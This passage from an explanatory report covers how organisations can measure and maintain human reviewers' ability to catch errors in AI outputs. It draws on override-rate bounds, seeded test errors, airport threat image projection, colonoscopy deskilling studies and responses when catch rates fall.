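A good test score also doesn't mean that review will improve real decisions. Caseworker B raised the number of correct files from 12 to 17, but the software was wrong in 40% of the test files. If it were wrong in only 10% of real files, B, working at the same rates, would correct 75 of the 100 errors in 1,000 files and wrongly change 75 of the 900 correct recommendations, so accuracy would stay at 90%. The office should therefore base its pass mark on both the software's real error rate and the harm from each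 kind of mistake.

The office can also test whether its training works, which was not possible in the trial in Pakistan. If it has 40 caseworkers to train, it can choose 20 at random to take the test before the practice and have the other 20 take it afterwards, so that everyone gets the training. If those who practised first catch more errors than the others without changing more correct recommendations, the practice has probably helped. If they do more of both, the practice may only have made them more suspicious of the software.

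## Checking that review still works and keeping reviewers skilled

A caseworker who passed the test in March may be missing errors by October because the software, the workload or the caseworker's habits have changed. The office therefore has to keep measuring how well caseworkers catch errors after their training ends. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues conclude that organisations can make oversight effective only by repeatedly evaluating it and adjusting its design.

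Reviewers are harder to assess on live work than on a test because nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers supervising an AI agent, distinguishes how carefully people think they checked, what they visibly did, and whether they fixed a defect that the researchers had planted. Review software can easily record visible behaviour, such as clicks and time spent, but only planted defects show whether people catch errors.

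### What routine records can show

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, and it puts an upper limit on the catch rate. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers override 0.5% of its outputs. In 1,000 cases, there are 50 wrong outputs and five overrides. Even if all five overrides were right, reviewers caught only five errors out of 50, or one in ten. If two of the five were mistakes, they caught three, or 6%. In general:

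catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ the AI's error rate

Ghanem recommends comparing the override rate with the AI's error rate, since someone who never overrides a system with known errors is not reviewing it. The error rate has to come from outside the review, for example from a random sample of cases that staff decide without seeing the AI's answers. Edits and escalations that correct an output should count as overrides, or the limit will be too low. A high override rate doesn't prove that review works, because the overrides may be mistakes.

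Time per case can reveal approvals made too quickly for a real review. If reading the records takes at least 40 seconds and a caseworker approves half their files in under ten, they are approving those files without reading the records. A long time is weak evidence of review, because the file may have been open during a break. Making people wait before they answer isn't a reliable remedy. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite an experiment in which people still missed rare targets when forced to wait.

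Two reviewers can agree on nearly everything even when neither is checking. If each approves 98% of outputs at random, they will agree about 96% of the time (0.98² + 0.02²). The statistic Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If these two reviewers agree on 96.5% of outputs, kappa is only about 0.1. Even when kappa is high, both reviewers may be making the same mistakes. Disagreements are often more useful than agreement rates, because they show where the rules are unclear.

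Errors that surface later provide another check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether someone found each defect during review, after review or once the work was in use. If caseworkers corrected 30 errors last quarter, and appeals revealed another 20 that they had approved, the caseworkers caught at most 60% of the errors. The true share is probably lower, because some claimants never appeal.

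### Seeding errors into live work

To measure the catch rate directly, an office can take old claims, attach wrong recommendations and mix them into the queue. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the estimate is 80%, but a different 50 might have given a different result. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate, where p is the observed share, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96:

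(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 50, this is (0.838 ± 0.117) ÷ 1.077, or about 67% to 89%. An office that requires a catch rate of 70% therefore hasn't yet shown that its reviewers reach it.

If reviewers catch 80% of seeded errors in one quarter and 35 of 50 in the next, the fall to 70% could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, an office needs about 290 seeded errors in each period. The office in the earlier routing example reviews 442 outputs a day, so if it added seeded errors equal to 3% of that number, it would reach 290 in about 22 working days.

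A seeded error must never affect a real person. The software has to block any letter or payment that would follow from it, tell the reviewer about it straight after their decision, and leave it out of the office's statistics. Staff should know that seeding happens, but not which files are seeded. Seeding doesn't catch reviewers changing correct outputs to wrong ones, so a specialist also has to check a sample of real overrides.

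Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that clinical laboratories in the United States already undergo a similar test, in which they must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. They also report that outside testers have seeded failures to test the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. They warn that such tests probably overstate how well people detect real failures, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

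### Fictional threats at airports

Airport baggage screening has the longest record of planting test errors in live work. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image. Cormier and Fobes evaluated the method for the US Federal Aviation Administration in 1996. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose catch rate falls below a threshold.

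Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. About 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the threats were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them.

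That is enough for a first indication, but the usual recommendation is at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.8 takes about 170 threats, by the formula that Buser and colleagues use. A caseworker who sees three seeded errors a day would need more than 11 working weeks to see that many. An office can therefore judge its team monthly but should judge individuals over several months.

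The scores also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that catching fictional threats reflects the ability to catch real ones, though it comes from one airport. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues describe found a link in one set of data and none in another.

Some fictional threats are easy to recognise as fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners who rated a sample of the images found visible flaws in 24% and unrealistic scenarios in 26%. Reviewers could also recognise invented errors in benefit files as fake, which is another reason to use the software's real mistakes, as in training. The office should also replace seeded errors regularly, because reviewers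 will learn to recognise old ones.

Screeners also miss rare targets more often than common ones, and reviewers of accurate AI are likely to have the same problem. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Seeding may reduce this effect as well as measure it. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with known results and gave feedback on them, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped students find only similar targets. Like practice files, seeded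 errors should therefore include both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen. All these experiments involved spotting something in a picture, so the results may not apply to reading a claim or a contract.

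### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Seeded errors measure how well reviewers check an AI's answers, but not whether they could still do the work alone. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced software to mark possible growths and used it only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

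The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained significant after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change.

With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. In a trial that compared only AI days with AI-free days, the software would have appeared to raise detection by about three percentage points, although the same doctors had found adenomas at least as often before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the benefits reported in earlier randomised trials.

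The study was observational, and other things also changed during it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests the heavier workload or unmeasured organisational changes could explain the fall. Osmani also doubts that doctors with about 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

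van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer another explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who rely on software to spot growths may pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. The Polish study can't test this because it didn't measure those tasks. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

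Later studies have not confirmed the decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
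|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had also gained more than a year of practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured performance after AI was gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A decline might therefore be real but temporary.

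A Japanese study did measure unaided work while AI was in regular use. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports on 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors who already found many adenomas continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. Ordinary learning over the three years could again have hidden a loss of skill from using AI.

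Together, the Norwegian and Japanese results make lasting skill loss in colonoscopy look less likely than the Polish study alone suggested. Other evidence is scarce. Ghanem offers arguments rather than new experiments, and a 2026 review by Sánchez found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. None of this work shows what happens to a caseworker or lawyer who spends years approving drafts.

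### Why a better system may weaken its reviewers

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that better AI can weaken oversight, because people keep their judgement through practice and a more capable system leaves them with less practice. In its example, a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years may lose the ability to notice a missing clause. The learned carelessness described earlier would add to this loss of skill.

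A more accurate system can still produce better results even if its reviewers get worse at catching errors. Suppose the system's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. In 1,000 cases, the number of errors that get through falls from 40 to 14, although reviewers catch only six errors instead of 60. The reviewers' decline is most dangerous when a good system suddenly fails. If an update pushes the error rate back up to 10% and the reviewers don't recover, 70 errors will get through.

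The usual remedy is scheduled practice without AI, much as pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this, along with separate audits of performance with and without AI. None of the proposals reports a trial showing that such practice preserves skill. The Polish study gives some reason for doubt, because almost half of the colonoscopies after AI was introduced were done without it, and detection in those still fell. Time without the software may not be enough unless people also get feedback on what they missed.

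Turning off a helpful tool can also harm patients or claimants, so practising on past cases is safer. An office can combine practice with its audit by having caseworkers decide a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's answers. They practise the whole task, and a specialist who checks their decisions learns how accurate both the caseworkers and the software are.

Rotation can mean changing tasks during a shift or alternating between reviewing AI outputs and doing the work from the beginning. Airports rotate screeners' tasks during a shift, and the EU allows them to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes, however, that little is known about how performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which the catch rate for fictional threats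 began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. This result supports short sessions for demanding visual work, but the study didn't test whether rotation preserves skill over months or years.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest using the software mainly where it helps. In their trial, only the inexperienced doctors found more polyps with it, so a clinic could let experienced doctors work without it and stay in practice at finding polyps themselves.

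### What to do when the catch rate falls

The office should decide in advance which results will make it act. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs validation like any other part of the workflow, with triggers for validating it again. For the office, these triggers should include a new version of the software, a change in the benefit rules and a poor score on seeded errors.

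Suppose the office requires a catch rate of 80% and reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 72%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Where a missed error could cost someone their home, the office shouldn't wait for evidence this strong before adding a second reviewer. It should also check whether the latest seeded errors were harder than earlier ones.

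The right response depends on why reviewers miss errors, which the office can investigate by having them decide similar files without AI.

| What the office finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers also get the cases wrong without AI | Retrain them and test them on new files |
| They are right without AI but accept its wrong answers | Redesign the review step or reduce the workload |
| They miss errors mainly in one kind of case | Narrow the system's use, so that people decide those cases from the beginning |
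| The records or the available time don't let anyone spot the error | Replace the review with another safeguard |
| Serious errors still get through after these changes | Withdraw the system |

Airports usually respond with retraining, but this will do little for caseworkers who already know the rules but have only two minutes per file. Narrowing the system's use is often quicker. If reviewers keep missing errors in seasonal workers' claims, the office can switch off the software's recommendations for those claims the same day.

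Another safeguard may work better than a person. A rule that compares each month's income with the €800 limit would find every refusal caused by averaging, if the monthly records are correct. For actions that are easy to reverse, an organisation could limit what the system may do and audit a sample afterwards. Ghanem expects this to catch more errors than having a person approve every action when volumes are high, but presents this as a hypothesis to test. Where the law requires human review, these safeguards can support the reviewer but not replace them.

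The office also has to look for people whom the weaker review has already harmed. If the software was wrong in 5% of 10,000 reviewed claims, it made 500 errors. Reviewers who catch 80% of them miss 100, and reviewers who catch 50% miss 250. The search should start with decisions made after the last good test result, since nobody knows exactly when the decline began.

An office can withdraw the system only if people can still do the work. Ghanem recommends rehearsing a shutdown and recording how long it takes. If deciding a claim from scratch takes 15 minutes, four caseworkers with seven working hours each can decide 112 claims a day. An office whose software handled 2,000 a day would have to know beforehand which claims to decide first and where to find more trained staff.
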